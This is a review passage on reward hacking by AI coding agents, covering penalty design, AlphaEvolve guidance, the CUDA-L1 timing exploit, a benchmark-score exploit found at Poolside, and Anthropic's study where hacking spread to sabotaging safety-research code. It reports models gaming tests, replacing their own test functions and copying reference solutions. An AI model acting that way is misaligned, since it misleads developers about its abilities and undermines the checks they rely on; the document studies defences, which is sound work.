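Many designers discourage unwanted behavior by subtracting something from the score. Google Cloud warns about this in its guidance for AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that improves programs by generating variants and scoring them. If the objective is

score − w × penalty

the agent may find that it does better by ignoring the constraint and accepting the penalty. It does so whenever the extra score exceeds w × penalty. Suppose that the score is the speedup and that breaking a rule costs 5 points. A rule-breaking program with a recorded speedup of 18 then gets 13, while an honest one with a speedup of 1.5 gets 1.5. The penalty would have to exceed 16.5 to reverse the order, and a larger fake speedup would overcome that as well.

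Capping the score makes penalties more dependable. If the score can never exceed 3, a penalty of more than 3 leaves a rule-breaking program below zero, however fast it appears. Google Cloud recommends increasing the penalty substantially and, if that fails, stating in the task description that solutions that break the rule are invalid regardless of their score. Such an instruction may not be enough, since CUDA-L1 concluded that prompting alone could not fix the timing exploit. Rejecting the program outright, as a correctness gate does, prevents a high score from offsetting the violation, but it requires a check that can detect the violation.

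Google Cloud also warns that when a score adds several weighted parts, the agent may raise one part and neglect the rest. It recommends lowering that part's weight, which may take two or three trial runs. Baronio and colleagues faced a similar problem when they chose the reward for correctness. Suppose a policy can either write a kernel that always works but only matches PyTorch's speed, or attempt one that is twice as fast. With a weight of 1 on correctness, the faster kernel must work 67% of the time to be worth attempting. This falls to 57% with a weight of 0.3, and to 50% with no separate reward for correctness.

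In their trials, with a weight of 1, the model concentrated on correct kernels and explored less for speed, and its reward stopped rising. The reward also stopped rising with a weight of 0, so they settled on 0.3. When they rewarded smaller models for intermediate steps such as compiling, the models wrote kernels that compiled but didn't necessarily work. These trials were small and don't establish that 0.3 would suit another model.

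Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, so that a program gets the same tests each time and chance doesn't decide which one wins. But fixed tests are easier to memorize, which is one reason to follow its further advice to try the winning program on data that the search never used. Running a program twice on the same input exposes one that depends on chance, but it wouldn't expose one that stores its first answer and reuses it.

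### Reports on newer models

Exploits have continued with later models and outside GPU code. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, found explicit hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These tests show what finished agents do when a task has a loophole, but not which rewards the developers used in training.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that, over one weekend during training, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, rose 20% to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The developers became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they found and fixed an exploit. They also describe a hack in which a model searched the web for reference solutions.

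Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to plan for loopholes, partly because models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training. It considers the problem especially serious in tests of agents, which can often run code or use the internet.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about possible hacks and trained it on programming tasks that had those loopholes. As the model learned to exploit them, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to the training rewards, including by sabotaging code meant for safety research. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting greatly reduced this other misbehavior, although the hacking continued. Because the researchers supplied the information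 about hacks, the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would have the same result.

### How well the repairs worked

Better checks have the strongest evidence, though most of it comes from the controlled comparisons with AutoTriton and Dr. Kernel rather than the case reports. CUDA-L1's reported average speedup fell from 18x to 3.12x after the repairs, which is consistent with their having removed a large false gain. But the developers changed several things and don't say how many of the final programs still contained a hack. Baronio and colleagues introduced both a stronger model and stricter rules, and don't report how many hacks they found before or after, so the contribution of each change is unknown.

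Checks written for known exploits can miss new ones, so CUDA-L1 adds a second model that examines a program whenever the reward jumps. The model also receives the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known hacks. The paper reports no error rate for this model. Lange and colleagues measured how accurately language models detect ordinary mistakes in kernels. Accuracy was 82% for compilation errors, 80% for memory errors and 73% for numerical errors, on sets of only 30 kernels each. During optimization, these checkers raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. A kernel written to deceive the checker could be harder to judge than one with an accidental bug.

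None of these cases tests a reward cap separately. The argument for a cap rests on the arithmetic above, which assumes that the size of the reward affects the size of the update. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in each group, which weakens that link most when a hack is the only success in its group. Baronio and colleagues saw hacking take hold under that condition.

Held-out tests, which play no part in the reward, can reveal a hack but don't remove the incentive for it. Two studies use them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* has agents improve GPU kernels and other algorithms against a measure that takes little compute, then scores the results on separate, more realistic tasks. *Steering RL Training* lets a model replace the function that tests its program, and counts a hack when the program passes the model's own version but not the full set of true tests. Both designs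 let researchers measure how often hacking occurs, which most case reports don't. But if a developer used the held-out score to choose which model to keep, the process would optimize that score too.

Old exploits can also remain in published data. Sakana released an archive of about 30,000 kernels, and *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel marked correct in the archive. If they judged that it gamed the test or only called PyTorch, they reviewed the next fastest, until one passed or none remained. Training a model on the archive's fastest kernels without such a review could teach it the exploits before reinforcement learning begins.
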